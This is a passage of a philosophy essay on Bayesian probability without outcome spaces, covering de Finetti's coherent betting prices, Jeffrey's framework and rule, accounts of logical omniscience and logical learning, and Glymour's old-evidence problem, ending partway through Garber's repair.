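Some Bayesians assign credences directly to propositions, so their theory of belief doesn't need an outcome space. They argue that people have opinions about propositions, such as "the patient has flu", but hardly ever about a complete way the world could be. This approach avoids the need to list every possible world, which nobody can do.

The rules of probability hardly change when they apply to sentences instead of sets of outcomes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version for sentences replaces P(Ω) = 1 with the rule that every logical truth has probability 1. If two sentences are logically incompatible, the probability that one or the other is true is the sum of their probabilities. Logically equivalent sentences get the same credence, so we can count them as one proposition. The propositions then form a Boolean algebra, a collection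 in which "and", "or" and "not" obey their usual laws. Kolmogorov's event algebras are also Boolean algebras, with sets as their members.

This version helps a little in the disease case. "Flu or cold" is not a logical truth, so the doctor need not be certain of it. Any algebra that contains "flu" and "cold" also contains "neither", and a doctor who gives "neither" a credence of 0.1 allows for an undescribed disease. But "neither" also covers food poisoning, hay fever and perfect health, so the doctor still has no proposition about the disease itself.

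### Prices for the events one has considered

In 1931, Bruno de Finetti worked out a version of probability theory in which an agent needs credences only in the events it has considered. He based probability on coherent betting prices. According to *On the Logical Structure of de Finetti's Notion of Event*, he did not want to base it on long-run frequencies because he doubted that events ever really repeat.

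In de Finetti's betting scheme, as described by Cifarelli and Regazzini (1996) in *De Finetti's Contribution to Probability and Statistics*, the agent names a price for each event on its list, and an opponent then decides how many tickets to trade and who buys. The prices are coherent if no set of trades guarantees the agent a loss (a Dutch book). De Finetti derived the rules of probability from this requirement. For example, if the agent prices a logical truth at 0.9, the opponent can make it sell, for $90, a ticket that is certain to pay $100.

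The list can be any collection of events. A doctor can assign probabilities to "fever" and "cough" without assigning one to "fever and cough". Jeffrey's *Subjective Probability* (2004) likewise doesn't require you to have an exact credence that there was once life on Mars, or that there was once intelligent life there. If you do have both credences, your credence in life can't be lower than your credence in intelligent life.

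De Finetti also priced uncertain quantities, and he called the fair price of a quantity its prevision. A doctor might price a ticket that pays $1 for every patient who comes to the clinic tomorrow at $30, without having any opinion about the chance of exactly 27 patients. Textbooks usually calculate an expected value from the probabilities of all the possible numbers, but de Finetti treated the probability of an event as the prevision of a quantity that equals 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't.

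### Adding an event to the list

An agent that starts with a short list of events will eventually want to add to it. De Finetti proved in 1949 that coherent prices for one class of events always extend to any larger class without changing the old prices. He called a related result the fundamental theorem of probability: if the old prices are coherent, the coherent prices for a single new event form a closed interval, which may be a single number. Mundici (2021) proves this theorem for Boolean algebras in *De Finetti for Mathematics Undergraduates*.

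Suppose a doctor prices "fever" at 0.7 and "cough" at 0.4, and then considers "fever and cough" for the first time. Call its price x. The old prices determine the rest:

| Combination | Probability |
|---|---|
| Fever and cough | x |
| Fever, no cough | 0.7 − x |
| Cough, no fever | 0.4 − x |
| Neither | x − 0.1 |

None of these can be negative, so x must lie between 0.1 and 0.4. *Generalized Logical Operations among Conditional Events* (2018) gives the general limits for two logically independent events. The upper limit is the smaller of the two prices, and the lower limit is their sum minus 1, or 0 if that is negative.

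A price outside the interval exposes the doctor to a guaranteed loss. If x is 0.05, an opponent can sell the doctor a $100 ticket on fever for $70 and one on cough for $40, and buy one on both from the doctor for $5. The doctor pays a net $105. If the patient has both symptoms, the doctor collects $200 and owes $100. If the patient has only one, the doctor collects $100, and if the patient has neither, the doctor collects nothing. The doctor therefore loses at least $5 in every case.

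*Constructive Probability, Foundations and Numerical Analysis for mathematical finance and machine learning* (2026) notes that financial theorists use the same mathematics. Market prices rule out riskless profit exactly when some probability function makes every trade fair. The theorem does not pick out one price from the interval in either field, and *Constriction for sets of probabilities* (2023) notes that de Finetti gave no specific method for choosing one.

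The interval can also be too wide to help, or too narrow to be reasonable. Suppose the doctor hears of a new disease, and compare three sets of old prices:

| Old prices | Relation of the new disease to the old events | Coherent prices for the new disease |
|---|---|---|
| Fever 0.7, cough 0.4 | Possible with any combination of them | 0 to 1 |
| Flu 0.6, cold 0.3 | Excludes both | 0 to 0.1 |
| Flu 0.6, cold 0.4 | Excludes both | 0 only |

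With the first set, the disease could account for any share of each combination, from none to all, so any price for it is coherent. With the last, the prices of flu and cold already account for all the probability, leaving none for the disease. A sensible doctor would lower those prices to make room for it, but de Finetti's theorem covers only additions that leave the old prices unchanged. The theorem therefore allows every refinement, but it allows an expansion only when the old prices leave some probability unassigned.

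In each row, the doctor has to know how the new event relates logically to the old ones. If fever and cough were incompatible, the price of "fever and cough" would have to be 0, which is below the minimum of 0.1, so the doctor would have to change at least one of the original prices. Jeffrey makes this point in *Bayesianism with a Human Face*, using prices of 0.3 and 0.8.

The digit case is harder because the relation is difficult to find. Someone who is certain of the axioms of arithmetic and the definition of pi considers "the digit is odd" for the first time. The axioms and definition either entail this or rule it out, so the interval is a single number, 1 or 0, and the person has to compute the digit to find out which. Someone who mistook the new event for an unrelated one would think the interval ran from 0 to 1, and might reasonably settle on one half.

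In Jeffrey's statement of the theorem, an assignment of numbers to some sentences is coherent exactly when it can be extended to a probability function on all the sentences of the language. Such a function gives 1 to every logical truth, so even if de Finetti's agent has only three credences, they must be credences that a logically omniscient agent could also have.

### An algebra with no smallest propositions

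De Finetti's agent starts with a few events and adds more. Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker, in work published in 1965 and 1966, started from an algebra in which no proposition is completely specific. Savage had kept states, acts and consequences apart, but in the Jeffrey–Bolker framework they are all propositions. If the agent's preference ranking of propositions meets certain conditions, a probability function and a utility function fit it, and the utility of a proposition is an average, weighted by probability, over the ways it could be true. If an act has two versions, with probabilities 0.3 and 0.1 and utilities 8 and 4, its utility is (0.3 × 8 + 0.1 × 4) / 0.4, or 7.

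An atom of a Boolean algebra is a consistent proposition that can't be made more specific without becoming a contradiction. A proposition that described a whole possible world would be an atom, because a complete description has no details left to add. The Jeffrey–Bolker algebra is atomless, so none of its propositions describes a whole world. In his later book, Jeffrey gives an example of why one might want an atomless algebra. "Heads" can be split according to whether the head on the coin faces north, and such splitting never has to stop.

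Propositions can be pictured as parts of a line one metre long. Each proposition is one or more stretches of the line, and its probability is their total length in metres. Any stretch can be cut into two shorter stretches, and single points do not count as stretches, so the algebra has no smallest member.

In the two-outcome model of the patient, "flu" was an atom, so the doctor could not express the difference between influenza A and influenza B. In an atomless algebra, "flu" always divides further. If the algebra contains every conceivable proposition, "flu" divides into those two types, though atomlessness alone doesn't guarantee this. Each type then has a probability before anyone has distinguished the two. An agent with this algebra never has to refine its awareness, because the algebra already contains every refinement.

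Jeffrey did not think people were like this. He called their actual preference rankings fragmentary, and he represented a person's state of belief by the set of all probability functions that agree with the person's opinions. The doctor who has prices only for fever and cough corresponds to a set of functions whose values for "fever and cough" range from 0.1 to 0.4. This approach handles missing opinions well but missing concepts less well, because every function in the set covers the full algebra. A doctor who has never heard of influenza B may correspond to the same set as one who knows all about it but can't decide how likely it is.

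### An agent that can refine its options

London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, extend the framework to agents who have not yet drawn every distinction. They keep a complete, atomless algebra in the background, but their agent begins with only a coarse part of it. To refine an option, the agent splits it in two using propositions it had not considered before.

In their example, an arborist and a baker find a rare orange in the wild and both want it. At first each sees only two possibilities, dividing the orange or fighting over it. Then they think about what dividing it might involve. The arborist mainly wants the seeds and the baker wants the rind, so splitting it that way is better for both than the vague compromise they had in mind.

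London and Mohseni prove that an agent should expect to gain by refining its best option if the refining itself uses up no utility. They assume that the agent expects the option's utility to be the same on average after refinement, and that it thinks the two refined versions might differ in value. Suppose dividing the orange is worth 10 to the arborist, who expects to find two equally probable versions, one worth 14 and the other 6. Their average is 10, but after refining, the arborist can choose the one worth 14. If each refinement uses up a fixed amount of utility and the expected gains shrink steadily, the agent should continue until the next expected gain is smaller than that amount.

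This models refinement, because the agent ends up with propositions that its own algebra lacked. It also shows how someone can have reason to look for a distinction without knowing what it will be. The arborist only needs expectations about how probable and how valuable the two versions will be.

But those expectations need their own probability space, whose outcomes are the possible results of refining, so the agent still has to know an outcome space in advance. The new propositions come from the background algebra, and the theorem concerns the value of finding them, not how to find them. London and Mohseni suggest handling an expansion, in which a wholly new act is added, by splitting a catch-all for acts not yet contemplated, so the agent must have included a catch-all from the start.

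### Evidence that nobody can put into words

Jeffrey is better known for his rule for uncertain evidence, which the doctor used with the unreliable thermometer. In an example he takes from Persi Diaconis and Sandy Zabell, a listener about to hear a record of a Shakespeare reading knows that the reader is either Laurence Olivier or John Gielgud and gives each a credence of about 0.5. As soon as the voice begins, the listener's credence in Gielgud rises to about 0.9.

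The listener can't have reached the new probabilities by conditioning on a description of the sound, because few people could give one. Jeffrey grants that definite features of the voice caused and justified the change, but he denies that the listener must therefore have become certain of some sentence. Such a sentence would be immensely long, and the listener wouldn't recognize it if somebody else wrote it.

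Let p be the old credences, q the new ones, and E₁, E₂ and so on a set of mutually exclusive propositions that together have probability 1 under p. Jeffrey's rule for any proposition H is:

q(H) = q(E₁) × p(H given E₁) + q(E₂) × p(H given E₂) + …

In Jeffrey's example, H is the proposition that the reader loved Vivien Leigh, which is likely if he is Olivier and unlikely if he is Gielgud. If those conditional probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, then lowering the probability that he is Olivier from 0.5 to 0.1 lowers the probability of H from 0.5 to 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18.

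The rule is right only if the experience leaves the conditional probabilities unchanged, a condition called rigidity. The listener learns nothing about Gielgud's love life from hearing the voice, so rigidity holds for the proposition about Vivien Leigh. It fails for "the record is scratched", because the listener can also hear the scratches, whoever is reading.

Jeffrey regarded neither conditioning nor his own rule as binding in every case. *Radical probabilism and Bayesian conditioning* describes his wider position, radical probabilism, as denying both that learning has an ideal, unbiased starting point and that a change of belief is justified only if it comes from learning something for certain. In a finite algebra, his rule can reproduce any change of credences that leaves zeros at zero, because one can always take the atoms as E₁, E₂ and so on. Given an atom, every proposition has probability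 1 or 0, so rigidity holds automatically. Jeffrey remarks that using the rule this way is "simply to start over from scratch".

Even so, the rule adds no propositions, because every term on the right uses a value of p(H given E) from the old algebra. Suppose the voice belongs to Ralph Richardson, whom the listener never considered. "Olivier or Gielgud" had probability 1 given Olivier and 1 given Gielgud, so its new probability is also 1, whatever the voice sounded like.

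Radical probabilism permits people to change their minds after thinking, not only after observing something, but Jeffrey still requires the old and new credences each to obey the rules of probability. If those rules cover arithmetic proof, then in the digit case a person who is certain of the axioms and has a credence of one half is already incoherent before doing the calculation.

### Outcomes rebuilt from propositions

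In 1936 Marshall Stone proved a theorem that limits the benefit of dropping outcomes. For any Boolean algebra of propositions, we can construct a set of points and match each proposition with a set of those points, so that "and" becomes intersection, "or" becomes union, and "not" becomes the points outside the set.

Mundici proves the finite case, in which the points are the atoms. The propositions built from "fever" and "cough" have four atoms, the four combinations in the doctor's table. "Fever" matches the set of the two atoms in which the patient has a fever. In the same way, each of the algebra's sixteen propositions matches one of the sixteen sets of atoms. Each atom makes every proposition in the algebra true or false, and Mundici calls such an assignment a possible world.

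An atomless algebra has no propositions that can serve as points, but it still has complete and consistent assignments of true and false to its propositions. For Jeffrey's coin, one such assignment might begin "heads, facing north, left of the crack in the pavement" and go on forever. No single proposition in the algebra expresses the whole assignment, so Stone's construction uses the assignment as a point.

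We can assign each proposition's credence to the set of points that matches it, and the resulting assignment obeys Kolmogorov's elementary rules. The earlier proofs about sets of outcomes then apply unchanged, so a theory of propositions still has a fixed domain and still requires logical omniscience to whatever extent its logic demands.

Omniscience and the fixed domain follow from the rules for propositions, whether or not anybody constructs Stone's points, which are a mathematical construction and need not correspond to anything people believe in. De Finetti's test for coherence also uses something like these points, since one has to check the agent's gains and losses under every possible combination of the events on the list, which for ten unrelated events means 1,024 combinations. *Infinite Previsions and Finitely Additive Expectations* (Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane, 2013), which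 extends de Finetti's theory to quantities with no upper or lower limit, assumes a set of states from the start.

De Finetti's list can grow, and adding an event logically unrelated to fever and cough splits each of the four points in two. So an agent that gains such a proposition also gains a finer outcome space, and the question of how it should add the proposition is the same as the question of how it should refine the space.

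### Whether the question has only changed its name

An argument on an internet forum began with a post asking how anybody knows that the outcome space for a die is {1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6} and not {1, 2, 3, 4, 5}. The post described an imaginary gambler who insists that sixes are impossible. Whenever he rolls a six, he rolls again, as most people would if the die fell on the floor.

A commenter replied that subjective probability doesn't need an outcome space, because people believe propositions and nothing in their minds corresponds to outcomes. The author answered that this only replaces the question of which outcome space to use with the question of which event space to use.

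For a fixed Boolean algebra of propositions, Stone's theorem shows that each proposition can be represented as a set of outcomes. Someone who models a die roll with sentences instead of sets must still decide whether "it comes to rest on an edge" is one of the propositions and whether "it shows one of the six faces" is certain, and using sentences makes neither decision easier.

The commenter was right, however, that a person can have a credence of one sixth in "six" without having considered what to do about a die that rolls under the couch. Credences describe what someone believes, not what is possible, so a gambler with credence 0 in "six" may be badly mistaken and still coherent. The author wanted more from a model than coherence, and asked why anyone would demand that beliefs fit together if they didn't also care whether the beliefs matched the world.

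The author's own way of choosing the list was to carry out the procedure and see what results it gives. Doctors discover diseases in much the same way, by examining patients who don't fit the existing descriptions. But the doctor also has to form the new description, whereas the gambler and his opponent could already describe a six. A Boolean algebra of propositions helps no more with forming that description than a set of outcomes does.

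## Credence in a mathematical fact

Even if we assign probabilities to propositions instead of outcomes, the rules of probability still forbid a credence of one half in the digit case, however reasonable it seems. They are also a poor guide to action. Hacking (2012), in *Slightly more realistic personal probability*, first published in 1967, complains that a person who bets on a remote digit of pi would have to compute it to comply with the theory, even if the computing cost more than the prize. Elga and Rayo (2021), in *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, describe a case with higher stakes. Professor Moriarty will set off a bomb unless John Watson solves a hard logic problem by noon. Seconds before noon, Watson learns that the answer is on a note within easy reach. He should obviously look. But a Watson who obeys the rules already has credence 1 in the answer, so even the small effort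 of looking would be wasted.

### What the agent has not ruled out

Suppose the digit is 7. Someone with credence one half in "odd" will accept $50 for a ticket that pays $100 if the digit is odd. The seller loses $50 in every logically possible world, so by the usual standard the loss is guaranteed and the seller is irrational. But nobody could foresee the loss without computing the digit. Hacking therefore counts a loss as guaranteed only if it happens in every personally possible world, meaning every world the person has not yet ruled out.

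Pettigrew (2020), in *Logical ignorance and logical learning*, develops the idea and defends the choice of worlds. He takes rationality to mean doing as well as one can from one's own limited point of view, so the worlds that count are those the person has not eliminated by observation, calculation or any other kind of thinking. He argues that counting only the actual world would make every losing bet irrational, and that counting only the logically possible worlds would make people irrational for not having done calculations they had no time to do.

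He requires credences to be a weighted average of truth values (1 for true, 0 for false) across the personally possible worlds, with weights that are never negative and sum to 1. Anyone who breaks this rule is open to a Dutch book, a set of bets that together lose money in all of those worlds, and some other set of credences would be closer to the truth in all of them.

In the digit case there are ten personally possible worlds at the start, one for each value of the digit. If they have equal weight, a calculation in two stages might go like this:

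| Stage | Values not ruled out | Credence in "odd" |
|---|---|---|
| Before calculating | 0 to 9 | 0.5 |
| A rough calculation shows that the digit is at least 7 | 7, 8, 9 | 0.67 |
| The full calculation gives 7 | 7 | 1 |

The axioms of arithmetic are true in all ten worlds, so the person can be certain of them and still give "odd" a credence of one half. Nine of the ten worlds are mathematically impossible, but the person can't yet tell which nine. The equal weights come from the symmetry of the problem, not from Pettigrew's rule, which would also permit a credence of 0.99 before any calculation.

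Each step in the table is ordinary conditioning, provided that the person already had a credence in "the digit is at least 7". The person could also condition on a statement about logic, such as "the axioms entail that the digit is odd", an idea due to the philosopher Daniel Garber. But people sometimes learn a logical fact that matches none of the sentences they have credences in. Pettigrew's example is someone with credence 1/4 in A, 2/3 in B and 3/4 in "A or B", who has no credence in "A and B". This person understands "or", which leaves four worlds, and the three credences determine their weights:

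| World | Weight before | Weight after learning that A and B are not both true |
|---|---|---|
| A and B both true | 2/12 | 0 |
| Only A true | 1/12 | 1/10 |
| Only B true | 6/12 | 6/10 |
| Neither true | 3/12 | 3/10 |

The new credences are 0.1 in A, 0.6 in B and 0.7 in "A or B". The first two now add up to the third, as they should when A and B can't both be true. Philosophers call this method superconditioning, and some use it to reconstruct Jeffrey's rule for evidence that nobody can put into words. With other sets of sentences, the old credences may fit many different weights, and the method then allows more than one answer.

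Both kinds of learning shrink the set of worlds, but considering a new sentence enlarges it, because the worlds must now also differ over whether that sentence is true. Pettigrew notes this in passing but offers no rule for assigning probabilities to the new worlds. For example, a doctor who has just heard of a new disease would have more worlds to consider, but no guidance on how probable to make the ones that contain it.

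### When it is worth doing the calculation

If people need only respect the logic they have noticed, someone who never notices any can believe almost anything. In Pettigrew's framework, a person who has not yet grasped what "or" means may give "A or B" a lower credence than A. Skipper and Bjerring, in *Bayesianism for non-ideal agents*, object that Hacking sets no minimum for what a rational person must notice, so a rational person can miss even the most blatant inconsistency. Hacking had hoped that bookmakers would keep people's credences consistent, even bookmakers with no more logical skill than their customers. The philosopher Ellery Eells replied that such a bookmaker will overlook the same mistakes as the customer.

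Pettigrew answers with a theorem of the statistician I. J. Good. If information is free and a person will condition on it, then by that person's own credences a later decision can be expected to go at least as well with the information as without it. Calculations aren't free, but the theorem still gives a way to compare their benefits with their costs. Suppose a person can win $100 by saying correctly whether the digit is odd or even. A guess is worth $50 on average and a finished calculation is worth $100, so a person who could do the calculation for less than $50 ought to do it. Seeing that "it is sunny" follows from "it is sunny and windy" takes almost no effort, so nobody has an excuse for missing it. A logic teacher has less excuse than a first-year student for doubting a standard law, because the teacher can check it with less effort.

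The comparison also explains why logical omniscience might look like an ideal. A being that could reason instantly and without effort would be obliged to work out every logical truth, but not to know the weather everywhere, since going out to look would still take effort.

However, the benefit depends on the credences the person starts with, so Good's theorem gives someone reluctant to calculate a reason to do so only if those credences are already reasonable. Somebody who for no reason gives "odd" a credence of 0.99 values a guess at $99, and so expects to gain only $1 from the calculation. If the calculation cost $5, they could decline to do it without breaking any of the rules.

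### Worlds where logic fails

Pettigrew takes no position on what the nine impossible worlds in the digit case are. In 1975 the philosopher and logician Jaakko Hintikka proposed explicitly adding such worlds, which look possible to the agent but aren't, to models of belief. An agent's credence in a sentence is then the total weight of the worlds, possible or impossible, in which the sentence is true. This allows a credence of one half in "odd", but the modeler has to decide how badly logic may fail in the extra worlds.

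If logic may fail in any way at all, some worlds make "it is sunny and windy" true and "it is sunny" false. An agent that gives such worlds enough weight will have no logical competence. Skipper and Bjerring also consider making the worlds obey a weaker logic, such as intuitionistic logic, which does not assume that every statement is either true or false. The agent then knows everything that follows in the weaker logic, however long the proof. This would not help with the digit, because intuitionists also accept finite calculations.

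A natural compromise is to require only that the worlds respect obvious steps, the kind that anyone can follow. Jens Christian Bjerring published a proof in 2013 that compromises of this sort don't work, and the version in Skipper and Bjerring is short:

1. Take any world where the axioms are true and "the digit is odd" is not, although it follows from them.
2. Write out the calculation as a proof, in which each line is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by an obvious step.
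3. The axioms are true in this world and the last line isn't, so there must be an earliest line that is not true.
4. Every line before it is true, so the world violates the obvious step that leads to it.

A world that respects every obvious step therefore respects every proof, so the agent is again logically omniscient. Elga and Rayo give a version of this argument that doesn't use worlds. If credence never drops from one line to the next in a chain of obvious entailments, it can't drop from the first line to the last. So if the first line is the conjunction of the axioms, an agent that is certain of it must also be certain of the digit.

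Skipper and Bjerring conclude that competence should be described by what the agent could conclude through reasoning, not by a restriction on the worlds, which they let be as illogical as one likes. Suppose an agent has the resources for n inference steps. If B follows from A in at most n steps and the agent's credence in A is x, then some stretch of reasoning would bring its credence in B to at least x. Someone who is 70% confident of rain can, after one step, be at least 70% confident of rain or snow. Two inferences that are each within the limit may exceed it when joined, which is why the agent does not end up logically omniscient. If computing the digit takes a million steps and the agent can manage a thousand, it can reasonably keep its credence at one half.

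The model handles the end of the calculation less well. Suppose the agent gives weight 0.5 to each of two worlds. Both contain the axioms, but one also contains "the digit is odd" and the other "the digit is even". Reasoning adds sentences to a world when they follow from those already in it. After enough steps, "odd" belongs to both worlds, and its credence rises from 0.5 to 1. But the definitions never let reasoning remove a sentence or discard a world, so "even" keeps its credence of 0.5. Pettigrew's agent would have discarded the "even" world at this point, and the step-counting model seems to need a similar rule.

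The worlds in this model are sets of sentences from one fixed language. Every combination of those sentences is allowed, however absurd, but if the language can't describe a disease, no combination will mention it.

### Ignorance about words

Robert Stalnaker, a longtime defender of the possible-worlds theory of belief, keeps all the standard rules. On his view, only one proposition is necessarily true, the one that holds in every possible world, and everybody believes it. If the digit is odd, "the digit is odd" and "two plus two is four" both express that proposition. Someone unsure about the digit doesn't know that the first sentence expresses it. This is a fact about language that could have been otherwise, so it can have a credence of one half.

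Stalnaker saw that treating mathematical ignorance as ignorance about words isn't enough. A logic student may know that each axiom of a system is a true sentence and that its rules lead only from true sentences to true sentences. In every possible world where those facts hold, all the theorems are true sentences too. The student would therefore know of each theorem that it is true, which no student does.

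So Stalnaker added that a mind can contain several separate belief states, or fragments, which guide it in different situations. Bjerring and Tang (2023), in *Fragmentation, metalinguistic ignorance, and logical omniscience*, recount an example the philosopher David Lewis gave about himself. Lewis used to believe that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east to west, that the railroad nearby ran roughly north to south, and that the two were roughly parallel. Each fragment may be consistent even though the beliefs contradict one another when combined.

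### Fragments and access

Elga and Rayo turn fragmentation into a theory of decisions. In their example, two people doing a crossword must fill in four blanks followed by the letters MT. Both know the word "dreamt" and can spell it, but only one of them thinks of it. Elga and Rayo describe the person who is stuck with a table that has a separate probability function for each kind of situation. The probability that "dreamt" is an English word with that spelling is high in situations where somebody has mentioned the word and low where nobody has. Every function obeys the rules of probability, and the person acts on the one that matches the current situation.

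A doctor who once read about a rare disease but doesn't think of it at the bedside is in the same position as the stuck solver, so the table represents that doctor well. The table doesn't help with a disease that nobody has described, because the doctor has no information about it that any situation could bring to mind.

In this theory, thinking is a series of changes in what a person attends to. Attending to some sentences makes the obvious logical connections between them available, and every function in the table conditions on those connections. In one example, Watson can pay £5 for a bet that pays £100 if a complicated sentence about sun and wind is true. The first of its three parts amounts to "it is sunny", the second denies that it is both sunny and windy, and the third amounts to "it is windy". At first Watson thinks the sentence might well be true. As he works through the parts,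 he conditions on how each "and", "or" and "not" behaves, until the sentence's probability reaches 0 and he turns the bet down. He decides what to think about next by expected utility, as with any other decision.

A person working out the digit would move from one half to 1 in the same way, one line of the calculation at a time. The theory requires some competence at every stage, and Elga and Rayo admit that their simple version requires rather a lot. A card player thinking about aces and hearts might correctly assign credence 4/52 to an ace, 13/52 to a heart and 1/52 to the ace of hearts. The theory then requires the player to assign 16/52 to "ace or heart" without time to do the arithmetic.

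Bjerring and Tang grant that the ignorance is about words and that minds are fragmented, but they raise a more serious objection. A fragment is still a set of possible worlds. Suppose one fragment contains the rules of inference and the information that certain premises are true sentences. Every sentence that follows from those premises by those rules is then true in every world in the fragment, whether the proof takes one step or a million. The agent is therefore omniscient about whatever follows from the contents of a single fragment, even though it isn't omniscient overall.

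A defender could deny that the premises and the rules ever occur in the same fragment. But then the agent couldn't be relied on to make even the simplest inference, and few people who believe in fragments want to accept that. The defender could also say that people know a rule only in particular instances. Bjerring and Tang find this unconvincing, because first-year logic students learn such rules in their general form and apply them.

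Elga and Rayo also defend their view by counting an entailment as obvious only between sentences the agent is attending to. Bjerring and Tang reply with an agent who is attending to two sentences, S and T, and to the rule for forming "and" sentences. The agent can obviously conclude "S and T". "T and (S and T)" is only slightly longer, and the agent already has all its parts in mind. It is hard to see why the agent could not conclude this sentence too, or the one after it.

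The objection is stronger in the digit case. The definition of pi and the rules of arithmetic would fit on one page, and a competent person can keep them all in mind together, so there is no missing information for another fragment to supply. The person just hasn't done the calculation, and dividing their information into fragments doesn't represent that.

### Digits as repeated trials

Some people would replace possible worlds with the outcomes of a repeatable procedure, as with the die in the forum argument. For the digit, the procedure is to pick a digit of pi that one knows no more about than this one and check whether it is odd. About half of such digits are odd, so the probability is one half. On this view, uncertainty about mathematics works the same way as uncertainty about dice.

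This is probably how most people arrive at one half, and it gives a reason to prefer one half to 0.99, which Pettigrew's rule does not. The person can also use it to revise their credence during a calculation, up to a point. Once they know that the digit is at least 7, the relevant trials are the digits known to be at least 7, and two thirds of those are odd. But the person has to replace the set of trials at each stage. The model with outcomes "odd" and "even" contains nothing about the calculation, so it does not determine when to replace the set or which new set to use.

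Critics reply that digits are the easy case, because there are infinitely many similar digits to compare each one with. An unproved conjecture about prime numbers has no such obvious comparison group. One could compare it with all conjectures about primes, with those that have survived a long computer search for counterexamples, or with those that most experts believe. The proportion of truths will differ between these groups, and the instruction to repeat the procedure doesn't specify which group to use. Logical induction, an algorithm that sets prices for unproved sentences, has to work without anyone choosing the group by hand.

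Sentences about the agent's own credences are even harder. An example is "your credence in this sentence is below one half". If your credence in it is below one half, the sentence is true, and you should be more confident. If your credence is one half or more, the sentence is false, and you should be less confident. Counting how many similar sentences are true can't tell you what credence to have, because whether this one is true depends on your credence in it.

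Repeating a procedure can show that a list of outcomes is wrong, but it doesn't correct the list. Suppose someone estimating the bias of a coin tosses it a hundred times and gets 48 heads. A friend then secretly swaps it for a two-headed coin. After the next hundred tosses all land heads, the person will surely suspect something, but their model assumes a single coin throughout and contains no event for a swap. A doctor whose patients stop matching the known diagnoses has the same problem.

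### A failure of retrieval

Schwarz thinks most of this literature is wrong to start from the claim that people give necessary truths a credence below 1. "Credence" is a term from a theory, so nobody has observed this. We observe people saying they don't know the twelfth digit of pi, accusing a cashier of giving the wrong change when they have miscounted it themselves, and making bad moves at chess. A model that allows a credence of one half that the digit is odd reproduces what people say without explaining why they say it.

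His own explanation is the same failure of access he sees in the weak chess player. He also gives the example of showing his ten-year-old daughter why a number is divisible by 3 exactly when the sum of its digits is. A two-digit number with digits a and b is 10a + b, which equals 9a + (a + b). Because 9a is always divisible by 3, only a + b matters. She already knew each fact he mentioned, and the explanation only helped her put them together.

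Impossible worlds seem to him to misdescribe such cases. The chess player knew that the opponent's bishop could move, so can't have been giving credence to a world where it couldn't. He finds fragmentation more promising but too crude, because the same person may easily combine two or three facts but fail to combine seven or eight. In his view, a proper account would describe how people search a large store of information held in many formats. The search might fail because part of the store is badly indexed, or because converting one format into another is too hard. He allows that there may be no simple and general account of this.

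Retrieval fits the chess example better than it fits the digit, which nobody has on record in any format. One could call the calculation a conversion from a definition into a decimal, but it might take a computer months. Somebody who has to bet before it finishes still needs a price, and one half is a better price than 0.99. An account of memory won't explain why, so even if Schwarz is right about the cause, we still need a theory of credence to explain it.

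His explanation might also cover a small part of the disease case. A doctor may see five patients with the same odd combination of symptoms, months apart, and fail to suspect a new disease only because the comparison never came to mind. Better retrieval would bring the five cases together. The doctor would still have to decide that they belong to one illness and describe it, and that description can't be found by searching old diagnoses.

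## Evidence known before the theory: Mercury's orbit

Learning a logical fact can also change someone's opinion of a theory about the physical world. In the nineteenth century the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier found that Mercury's perihelion, the point where the planet comes closest to the Sun, moves round the Sun slightly faster than Newton's theory predicts, even after accounting for the pull of the other planets. The excess is about 43 arcseconds a century (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree), and no accepted theory explained it. On 18 November 1915, more than half a century later, Albert Einstein derived this excess from his general theory of relativity. Howson (2017) reports in *Putting on the Garber Style?* that the astronomers' estimate was 45 arcseconds, give or take 5. Einstein had not used the orbit to construct the theory, and he wrote that the result gave him heart palpitations.

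Einstein had reason to be excited. According to Weinstein (2022), he and his friend Michele Besso had tried the same calculation for Mercury's orbit in 1913 with an earlier set of equations, and Einstein got 1,821 arcseconds.

### Glymour's problem

Physicists took the orbit as strong evidence for general relativity. In 1980 the philosopher Clark Glymour argued that Bayesians can't agree with them. Bayesians usually say that evidence E confirms a theory T if P(T given E) is higher than P(T). But everyone concerned already knew about the orbit, so P(E) = 1, and therefore:

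P(T given E) = P(T and E) / P(E) = P(T) / 1 = P(T)

On this definition, known evidence confirms nothing. Glymour also mentions Copernicus, who relied on very old observations, and Newton, who relied on Kepler's laws. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy introduces Bayesian confirmation with a case that avoids the problem. Astronomers measured the Sun's bending of starlight in 1919, after Einstein had predicted it, so they could start with a low credence in the result.

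Being nearly certain of the evidence causes almost the same problem as being certain of it. If T entails E and P(E) is 0.99, conditioning on E raises a credence of 0.4 in T only to 0.404. It therefore helps a Bayesian little to reply that nobody is absolutely certain of an observation, although van Fraassen (1988), in *The problem of old evidence*, thinks this reply would remove the problem altogether if it were right.

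Daniel Garber's *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory* (1983) distinguishes two questions. The historical question is how thinking about a known fact, Mercury's orbit, made Einstein more confident in his theory in November 1915. The other is why the orbit is still good evidence for someone who learned all this years ago and whose confidence no longer changes. Garber's repair is meant to answer the historical question.

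### Garber's repair

According to Garber, Einstein learned that T entails E. If he had been logically omniscient, he would have seen every consequence of T as soon as he thought of it, and his first credence in T would already have taken the orbit into account. Garber concludes that Bayesians need an account of logical learning even to explain ordinary empirical science. He also thinks it absurd to call people irrational for not knowing the smallest prime above a million while excusing them for not knowing how many volumes the Library of Congress holds.

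I. J. Good had suggested that someone who learns that T entails E should set P(E given T) to 1 and adjust their other credences to fit. Garber points out that this changes nothing when E is old evidence, because P(E given T) is already 1.

He has the agent condition on the entailment instead. To make this possible, he gives up the idea of one language for the whole of science and compares the Bayesian method to a hand-held calculator, into which a scientist enters only the sentences that matter to the problem. For Mercury there are three:

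- T: general relativity is true.
- E: Mercury's perihelion advances by the observed amount.
- "T entails E".

The sentences T, E and "T entails E" are each atomic, which means the calculator does not use their internal structure. The outcomes are the eight ways of making the three sentences true or false. "T entails E" is true in four of them and false in the other four, so a bet against it does not lose in every outcome, and it can have any credence from 0 to 1.

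Nothing so far connects the third sentence to the other two. Garber therefore requires, for any A and B:

P(A and B and "A entails B") = P(A and "A entails B")

This gives probability 0 to any case in which A is true, A entails B, and B is false. Someone who is certain of A and of the entailment must then be certain of B.

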